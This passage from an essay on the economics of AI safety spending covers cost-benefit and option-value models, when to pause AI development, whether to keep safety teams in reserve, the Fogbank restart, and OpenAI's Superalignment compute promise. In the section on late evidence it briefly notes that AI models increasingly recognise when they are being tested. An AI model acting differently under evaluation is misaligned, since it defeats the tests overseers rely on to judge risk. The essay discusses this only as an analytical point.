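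How much to spend depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumed a 1% risk that AI would cause human extinction, in a single event ten years from now. The median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was much higher, at 5% or 10%. He also assumed that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gave no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

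Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
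| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The date matters less than one might expect. Moving the danger from 5 years away to 20 lowers the amount worth spending each year by about two-fifths, partly because spending over more years makes up for spending less in each one. Being wrong about whether the spending reduces the danger makes a bigger difference. However, each of Jones's calculations assumes that the people paying know when the danger will come, so none of them models a truly unknown date.

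He then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which is about 260 times the invented laboratory's safety bill.

The best level of spending was zero in a third of the runs. This happens when the risk is so low, or spending so ineffective, that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the ten-year risk falls to about 0.3%. The 8.1% average therefore combines many runs in which a country should spend enormous sums with many in which it should spend nothing, and a government does not know which case applies to it.

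Jones has no data on how much risk a dollar removes, so his effectiveness figures are assumptions. The field may also be unable to use $310 billion a year well. Cook and Corlouer noted in 2022 that funders were already short of large, promising projects and of people to vet them. The case for spending more than governments do now is stronger than the case for any particular percentage. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, make a similar case for spending on nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, using standard cost-benefit analysis that does not depend on giving great weight to future generations.

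### Sums built on guesses

All these calculations rely on guessed probabilities. Cook said of his roughly 40 inputs, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." Cotton-Barratt asked a handful of colleagues. A figure such as 15.8% of GDP is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, even though it looks like a measurement. An author who wanted a different answer could have chosen different guesses.

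Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem by starting with the cost of a precaution instead of a forecast. Analysts then calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for the precaution to be worthwhile. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has argued for using this method widely when officials cannot put numbers on a rule's benefits. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) notes that American budget officials already recommended such calculations, though only as one aid to a decision.

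Many disagreements about the hazard rate don't affect the safety budget. If one adviser puts the rate at 5% and another at 30%, both estimates are above the 2.4% threshold, so the laboratory should keep its precautions. The advisers need to settle their differences only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

But someone still has to judge which side of the line the hazard is on. Farber doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can set reliable upper and lower limits for it, and he lists several psychological reasons they may set the limits too low. The calculation also needs figures for the loss and the share of risk removed, and those may be guesses too.

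Farber is especially concerned about dangers that are probably small but might be very large. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an 80% chance that its hazard rate is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 15%. The rate is probably far below the 2.4% threshold, so a manager who asks only whether it is more likely than not to exceed the threshold will cancel the precautions. Yet the average rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 3.4%, so the laboratory should keep them. To calculate this average, the manager needs probabilities for both cases, the kind of forecast that break-even analysis was supposed to make unnecessary.

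The method also becomes less useful as the possible loss grows. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Precautions that cost $1.2 billion a year and removed a tenth of that risk would break even at a hazard rate of about one in 280,000 a year, and nobody can tell whether the true rate is above or below that. Almost any precaution, even one against an imaginary danger, would pass this test if its supporters could claim that it removed a tenth of the risk. With losses on this scale, the claimed reduction in risk deserves most of the scrutiny. Engineers can at least partly test it, for instance by checking how often monitoring catches dangerous behaviour that a red team has planted.

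## When is it better to wait for more evidence before paying?

The break-even rule compares paying for a precaution this year with going without it. A third option is often to wait, learn more about the danger and decide later. A precaution that easily passes the break-even test can still be a bad purchase today if a few months of research might show that it isn't needed. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

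### Choices that nobody can undo

Suppose a government could build on a wild valley, and the buildings would be worth 10 in some unit of money. Left alone, the valley is worth either 0 or 18, with even odds, depending on which species live there. The average is 9, so a government that has to decide today should build. But suppose a one-year survey would show which value is right, and the delay would cost 1. Half the time the valley is worth 0, and the government builds and gets 10. Otherwise it keeps a valley worth 18. Waiting is therefore worth 14 on average, or 13 after the cost of the delay, compared with 10 for building today. With the survey available, building today is better only if the buildings are worth more than 16, instead of more than 9.

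Building in a wild valley requires a stronger justification because the loss of the valley is permanent, whereas a government that waits can still build next year. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. It applies even to a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about averages. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will approve irreversible projects too readily.

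The OECD describes the extra value of waiting as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn more before making it. If a laboratory will know no more next year than it does today, it gains nothing by waiting.

Companies face the same problem when they invest. As Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out, a company usually cannot get its money back, but it can often delay and watch how prices and costs develop. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck turned this into a formula in a 1994 book, whose relation to the earlier work on wilderness is the subject of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. If a project costs I and its value V drifts up and down unpredictably,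 the company should invest only once V reaches

V* = I × β ÷ (β − 1)

Here β is a number greater than 1. It depends on the interest rate r, on the share of the project's value that the company gives up for each year it waits, δ, and on how much the value fluctuates, σ:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

If the discount rate is 4%, each year of waiting gives up 4% of the project's value, and that value has a volatility of 20% a year, the project has to be worth twice its cost before investing is better than waiting. If volatility is 40%, it has to be worth 3.7 times its cost, because there is more to learn by waiting. If volatility stays at 20% but each year of waiting gives up 10% of the value, the project only has to be worth 1.3 times its cost.

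For a safety measure, V is the harm it can be expected to prevent, and δ is mostly the protection lost by waiting. A more dangerous wait therefore lowers the threshold for adopting the measure. The exact multiples are a poor guide for AI because the formula assumes that the value changes gradually, while a single failed test or break-in can change what people believe about a model overnight.

### Sunk money and lasting harm

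A power company that installs scrubbers on a coal plant cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution could also ruin a lake permanently, so there is also a reason to act early. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, found that when both the spending and the damage are irreversible, two thresholds guide the best policy, one environmental and one economic.

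Charles Kolstad examined the same conflict in 1996 for pollution that accumulates, as greenhouse gases do. The fact that pollution lasts justifies extra caution today only if people might later want to remove more of it than they can. If even the worst plausible news would only lead them to stop polluting, they can wait for that news without regret.

Some AI precautions sink much more money than others. A laboratory that builds a data centre to RAND's highest security standard cannot recover the cost if no one ever tries to spy on it. Monitoring is easier to stop because most of its cost is compute, which the laboratory can return to other work the following month. Starting it early therefore risks little more than a few months' spending. This makes option value a much better argument for delaying an expensive building than for delaying monitoring. The argument can also apply to laws, since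 a bad rule may be hard to repeal once agencies and companies have organised themselves around it.

The harm may also be permanent. If thieves copy a model's weights, its developer cannot delete their copies, and better security next year will protect only later models.

*Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, shows that expecting to learn more can justify either more or less caution today, depending on people's attitude to risk. The paper studies a harm that builds up over time. Better science will let people respond well later, so they can take a little more risk now. But people may also learn that the harm is severe, which is a reason to leave a safety margin now.

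Expected learning justifies more precaution now only if prudence, which measures how much more people save when the future becomes less certain, is more than twice risk aversion. In a common economic model, a person with consumption c has a risk aversion of γ/c and a prudence of (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Economists often assume that γ is above 1. If so, the prospect of better science is by itself a reason for slightly less precaution today, and acting early has to be justified by the harm being irreversible.

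### A worked example

Suppose a precaution has a one-time cost of 6 and completely prevents a harm of 60. There is a 30% chance that the hazard is real. The expected harm from never acting is 18, so acting now easily passes the break-even test.

If the laboratory waits, it will find out whether the hazard is real. If it isn't, the laboratory saves the whole 6. If it is, the laboratory still pays 6, unless the harm comes first. Call the chance of that q. The expected cost of waiting is

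0.3 × [(1 − q) × 6 + q × 60] = 1.8 + 16.2q

This is less than 6 as long as q is below about 26%. If a real hazard has a 10% chance of striking each year, q is 10% when the evidence takes one year to arrive, 19% when it takes two and 27% when it takes three. Waiting is therefore better for the laboratory if the evidence takes two years, but not if it takes three. If the yearly chance doubles from 10% to 20% in the second year, q is 28% after two years, so the laboratory should wait only if the evidence takes one year.

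Waiting is cheaper only if q is below a limit, and that limit falls as the harm grows. Raising the harm from 60 to 600 lowers the limit from 26% to about 2.4%. The limit also falls when the hazard is more likely to be real, because the laboratory will probably have to pay the 6 anyway. With a harm of 60 and a 60% chance that the hazard is real, the limit is about 7%.

So far the laboratory could always act later. In practice, the specialists it needs may have left, or the government may need a law that takes too long to pass. Suppose q is 10%, and there is also a 30% chance that action is no longer possible when the evidence arrives. Waiting now costs

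0.3 × [0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 60)] ≈ 7.8

Acting now is better than simply waiting. But the laboratory may be able to pay a smaller sum, k, to make sure it can still act later, for example by training staff or preparing the software.

| Choice | Action always possible later | 30% chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 18 | 18 |
| Act now | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Pay k to stay ready, then wait | not needed | 3.4 + k |

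Paying to stay ready is the cheapest choice as long as its price, k, is below about 2.6. If k is 2, for instance, the total cost is 5.4. The laboratory has then spent a third of the price of the full precaution without yet having any protection, but this is still cheaper than buying the precaution or waiting.

### Economic models of slowing AI

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI. In most of their models, the precaution is to develop or adopt AI more slowly, and the drawback is that people go without its benefits in the meantime.

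*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows.

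In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. It causes damage of one to five times an affected industry's output, and half the industries that use the technology cannot switch away from it. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth should speed up adoption instead.

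Companies would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

Forty years is a very long time for a technology whose best-known product, ChatGPT, reached 100 million users within two months. The forty-year estimate also assumes that a disaster would become apparent on the same schedule whether every industry uses AI or none does, so society could learn about the danger without using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that early use might teach people about the dangers or increase them.

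Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but causes damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If people learned nothing from using AI, adopting it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then stop, adopting it is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%.

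Gans compared this with what he calls lab learning, where evidence arrives without anyone using AI in the real world. His results show how learning should change early adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist here would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
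| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

This case for speed is strongest for harms that people can notice, survive and reverse. Gans was writing mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Real use may reveal things about such harms that laboratory tests would not, because people change their behaviour in response to a product. The argument fails for a disaster that comes without smaller warnings, because people would learn about the danger only when the disaster happened.

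*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by letting time pass. Some side effects become visible only after enough time, however widely the product is used. The paper recommends a cap on how far a company can scale up in each period, which the regulator raises or tightens as evidence comes in. It proves that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much the company cares about harm to others. Among policies with that guarantee, the cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

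The proof does not determine where to set the cap. In June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 public call for a six-month pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

### Whether to pause early or late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accounts for the deaths that happen while people wait for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, these people would live longer on average with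 a launch unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

If safety work reduces the risk over time, waiting makes sense until the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5%, m₁ is the later rate of about 0.07%, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives these results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
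|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because waiting helps little if the work is very slow and ends soon if it is very fast.

Many people would find the first row monstrous. That result follows from giving no weight to future generations and valuing a very long life at 35 times an ordinary one. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, and he says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

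Bostrom's advice about when to pause depends less on those values. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he would move quickly until it exists and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. His model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The value of one more month of pause is

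m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the danger of running the existing model for that month. Early on, A is large and w is small. Later, most of the dangerous steps are over, while the model in use has become dangerous itself. By about month 17, another month of pause adds more risk than it removes, even if the laboratory moves its research compute into safety.

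Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, reduces this chance to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, a pause only prolongs the danger.

Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about whether safety research on today's models will still protect people from much stronger ones. In Gan's main scenario, today's research keeps its full value, and stronger models don't make safety research more productive. Gan shows that if either assumption is wrong, a later pause can be better, provided the risk does not become unacceptable before the pause starts. Researchers could investigate the disagreement by testing how well safety methods developed for one generation of models work on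 the next.

While it waits, a laboratory may also lose the ability to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a rival. In its baseline, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. If both pause for two years, the time the rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six. A plan to pause later is worth much less if the leader expects to have lost most of its lead by then.

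### When evidence comes late or nobody acts on it

The case for waiting depends on evidence arriving before the harm, and on people understanding it and acting on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites an older warning that a chance to decide later is a real option only if there is a credible right to act, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision to make at the later date. A company that waits to buy software can lose only the profit it might have made, but the harm has no such limit when a laboratory waits to install safeguards.

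The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe arises partly because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. In the worked example, slow evidence increases q. Slow evidence may also be out of date when it arrives, because a two-year study of one model may provide little information about the model that has since replaced it.

Tests can also miss the danger. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes any single test 80% of the time. Such tests can separate terrible systems from plausible ones, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Real tests are also limited because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

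The worked example can show how reliable the evidence has to be. Keep q at 10% and assume that the laboratory will still be able to act. Let s be the chance that a real hazard leads to action in time, provided the harm has not already happened. If the laboratory misses the warning, it eventually suffers the harm of 60. Waiting then costs

18 − 14.58s

This is less than the cost of acting now, which is 6, only if s is above about 82%. False alarms raise this threshold. If the evidence wrongly indicates danger in a fifth of the cases where there is none, s has to be above 88%.

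If the laboratory waits, it will respond to a real hazard only if the tests reveal it, staff recognise it and managers act on it. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 73%. Waiting then costs about 7.4, so the laboratory should act now, although each step looks fairly reliable by itself. The last step may be the weakest, because evidence about a new danger is often ambiguous and a manager under pressure can ask for more tests. Bostrom similarly writes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results.

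Better tests and firmer rules for responding to their results can make waiting sensible again. If each of the three chances rises from 90% to 95%, the combined chance becomes 86% and the cost of waiting falls to about 5.5, slightly less than the cost of acting now. A laboratory that wants to wait should therefore be able to say what evidence it expects and when, and who will have to act on it.

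## Does it pay to hold safety staff and compute in reserve?

A laboratory can be right to keep its safety team even in a year when the team seems to cost more than it is worth, provided the restart cost is high enough. The restart cost is the money, time and exposure involved in rebuilding a team that has been closed. Closing the team saves the salaries, but the laboratory faces the restart cost if the danger appears and it has to hire again.

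### Why closing later can be better than closing now

The standard economic model comes from *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989). A company sells a product whose price moves unpredictably, and it has to pay a lump sum to enter the market and perhaps another to leave. Dixit found that the company should enter at a higher price, and leave at a lower one, than simple accounting suggests. Between those two prices, it should carry on with whatever it is already doing. Under simple accounting, it would enter once the price covers the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and leave once the price no longer covers the running cost.

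Real companies seem to behave this way. In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit observed that they stay in business for long periods despite operating losses. "Hysteresis" means that a company's behavior depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

The same model can be applied to a safety team if the price is replaced by P, the harm that the team prevents in a year. Suppose the team costs $20 million a year to run and $60 million to rebuild, and closing it is free. Assume also a discount rate of 4% and a value of P that has no trend but a volatility of 20% a year. In millions of dollars, the two situations are then worth

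with a team: P ÷ 0.04 − 20 ÷ 0.04 + B ÷ P

without a team: A × P²

The term B ÷ P is the value of being able to close the team later, and A × P² is the value of being able to start one. At the level of P where the laboratory should start a team, having one must be worth exactly $60 million more than not having one. At the level where it should close the team, having one and not having one must be worth the same. At both levels, the value of having a team and the value of not having one must also change at the same rate as P changes, since otherwise the laboratory would do better to act slightly earlier or later. These four conditions determine A, B and the two levels.

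The laboratory should start a team when it would prevent about $34 million of harm a year, and close it only when that falls below about $14 million. Simple accounting would put these levels at $22.4 million and $20 million. A team that costs $20 million a year and prevents $15 million of harm is therefore worth keeping, although a laboratory without a team should not start one on those terms. If rebuilding costs only $10 million, the two levels are still far apart, at $26 million and $16 million. Dixit likewise found a substantial gap even when entry and exit costs were small.

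Research may be an exception to Dixit's argument. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a company with a research project whose outcome is unpredictable. The company sometimes does best to abandon the project quickly as its prospects worsen, even while it still expects a profit. So the argument supports keeping an incident-response or monitoring team more clearly than it supports keeping every line of safety research.

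### A team that costs $20 million a year

Dixit's model leaves out the time it takes to rebuild a team. In the version above, the new team starts work on the day the laboratory pays for it.

Suppose instead that rebuilding takes 18 months and that the laboratory loses $100 million a year while it has no team. It needs the team only once an emergency starts, which has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and it needs the team permanently from then on. The $60 million for rebuilding is in addition to normal salaries.

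At that rate the emergency is ten years away on average, so closing the team saves an average of $200 million. When the emergency comes, the laboratory pays $60 million to rebuild the team and loses $150 million during the gap, for a total of $210 million. Keeping the team is therefore slightly cheaper on average.

The comparison can be written as a yearly rule, much like the break-even rule. If c is the running cost, h the yearly chance of needing the team, K the cost of rebuilding, g the length of the gap in years and D the yearly loss during it, the team is worth keeping as long as

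c < h × (K + g × D)

Here the inequality is 20 < 0.1 × 210. The length of the gap matters much more than the interest rate, which makes almost no difference because discounting shrinks the savings and the later costs in the same proportion.

| Time to rebuild | Cost when the emergency comes | Yearly chance above which the team is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $110 million | 18% |
| 12 months | $160 million | 12.5% |
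| 18 months | $210 million | 9.5% |
| 24 months | $260 million | 7.7% |
| 36 months | $360 million | 5.6% |

Two managers who agree about the danger will disagree about closing the safety team if one expects to hire replacements in six months and the other expects it to take two years. This disagreement is easier to settle than one about the hazard rate, because the laboratory can check how long it took to fill its last few specialist jobs.

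Closing comes close to breaking even on average, but it leaves the laboratory worse off in about 65% of cases. It saves money only if the emergency takes more than 10.5 years to arrive, and with a steady 10% chance a year the probability of that is e^(−1.05), or about 35%. The average is close to even because a few very long quiet spells bring very large savings.

If the hazard grows with capability, closing makes less sense. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year and doubles every year, so that it first exceeds 9.5% in the fifth year. To have a team in place by then, the laboratory has to start rebuilding halfway through the third year. It will have saved $50 million from two and a half years of salaries but will have to spend $60 million on rebuilding, so it loses money even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

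The answer also depends on who suffers the harm, as it does with the break-even rule. If only a tenth of the losses during the gap fall on the laboratory, the emergency costs it $75 million instead of $210 million, and closing the team saves the laboratory money.

### Keeping a small core

A company can also mothball an activity, which means stopping it but paying to keep it ready for a quick restart. Shipowners do this when freight rates are low, by laying up ships instead of scrapping them. Dixit and Pindyck included this option in their 1994 book on investment. Mothballing is worthwhile only if upkeep costs much less than normal operation and restarting costs much less than building from nothing.

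For a safety team, mothballing would mean keeping a few experienced people, their tools and their records. Suppose this core costs $5 million a year, cuts the cost of rebuilding to $15 million and shortens the gap to six months. An emergency then costs $65 million. The expected yearly cost is 5 + 0.1 × 65, or $11.5 million, compared with $20 million for the full team and $21 million for no team.

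But the core has to be able to train newcomers quickly. If it only reduces the cost of rebuilding to $50 million and the gap to 15 months, the expected yearly cost is $22.5 million, and the laboratory would do better to keep the whole team or close it. A laboratory could find out which case applies by holding a drill in which the core brings in staff from other teams and handles a staged incident with them.

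The case for holding a small core of staff in reserve is strongest for skills that a laboratory needs rarely but urgently, such as investigating a major breach. It does not apply to a team that prevents harm every day, such as the one that answers monitoring alarms, because closing that team would expose the laboratory immediately.

### Fogbank

The United States government learned how hard restarting production can be when it tried to resume making a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, whose composition and purpose are secret. American plants made Fogbank in the 1980s. The government ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled the main plant, then found in 2000 that it needed more to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines.

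GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how workers made the material, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. NNSA, which looks after the warheads, recognised this as one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and consider an easier substitute.

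All three parts of the plan went wrong. The new plant was the first manufacturing facility built at its site in 30 years, and it opened about a year late, which halved the two years set aside for relearning the process. The agency stopped funding the pilot plant after 2003 because other programmes had priority, and only partly made up for this when it resumed the work in 2004. It dropped the substitute because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before, although it had warned against this assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead.

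In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, including $22 million to solve the production problems and $23 million to develop the substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on stand-by for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

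One problem was that the new process produced purer Fogbank than before, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal. The warhead turned out to need the old level of impurity, so the agency had to change the process to restore it.

The NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributes the trouble to the normal difficulties of starting a complex production line, but admits that the loss of experienced staff made the job harder.

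This does not mean the government should have kept the plant open. If stand-by had cost as much as it did at the assembly plant, ten years would have cost $240 million, far more than the $69 million overrun. A full comparison would also include the cost of the new plant, which GAO does not give separately. GAO blames much of the delay on poor management, including an unrealistic schedule and a programme manager with no authority over construction. The clearest mistake was closing the plant without keeping good records and then planning the restart as if it would be routine.

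Records have limits too. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skills and knowledge that people cannot fully write down. If all the designers retired without training successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

Their best evidence is the time the Soviet Union took to copy the American atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on the same research, reports that a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet physicists were among Europe's best, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to create it. Missing know-how explains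 only some of the delay, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war.

Good records do help. The Rocky Flats plant, now closed, made plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff still use those documents to make decisions about today's weapons.

An AI safety team probably has both kinds of knowledge. It can write down its test procedures and the history of past incidents, but it is harder to write down how an experienced investigator recognises which odd results are worth a second look. A laboratory that plans to shrink a team can preserve more of this skill by first having the people who are leaving train those who stay.

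### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already led OpenAI's alignment research. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of the existing alignment team joined the new one. The main addition was compute, as OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

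People read this promise in different ways. The words "to date" limit it to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the promise, which made it sound as if the 20% might also apply to future compute. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The schedule was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth.

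These differences are large when a company is growing fast. For example, a hypothetical laboratory that starts with 100 units of compute in the first year, and whose compute doubles each year, would have 1,500 units in total over four years.

| Reading of the promise | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the first year's amount, every year | 20 units | 1.3% |
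| 20% of the first year's amount, every year | 80 units | 5.3% |
| 20% of all compute, every year | 300 units | 20% |

The most generous reading gives safety researchers 15 times as much as the least generous one.

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said that it received very little compute, never close to 20% of what had been secured by July 2023. The team had to compete for compute in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

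Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning.

A 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI #16*, gives a more precise figure. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share of the company's compute at 1% to 2%. A researcher added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

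Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the ten-month-old team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. The team had published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

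In a letter to United States senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI gave a different account of the promise. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had then secured to AI safety over several years. It said that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this account. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research but said that many teams would contribute. But it also said that the compute was for the problem of controlling superintelligence, which is narrower than AI safety in general.

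The evidence that the team was short of compute is good. Leike said so publicly, and two groups of reporters heard similar accounts two years apart, though they may have shared some sources. Most of the sources were anonymous, partly because departing staff could lose their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker, because the promise was loosely worded. OpenAI interprets it as allowing the company until July 2027 to use the compute and to count any team's safety work towards the total. It has published no figures that would let an outsider check.

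Researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because they expected the promised compute. Leike told The New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". Managers later called the offer unrealistic, and thezvi objects most strongly to the fact that people had acted on it.

### What happened to other teams

OpenAI lost more of its safety staff after disbanding the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), estimated that by August 2024 nearly half of those who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. If his estimate is roughly right, OpenAI had lost much of the experience that would make restarting the work cheap.

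In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it broke up Mission Alignment, a team of a few people, and moved its members to other work.

A company loses less by reassigning safety staff than by dismissing them, because they may continue similar work and the company can bring them together again. But breaking up the team still removes a leader who can ask for compute and a budget that others can see shrinking. Each former member then has to persuade a new manager that the old work matters. Outsiders can count the people who left, but they usually cannot tell how much safety work the reassigned staff still do.

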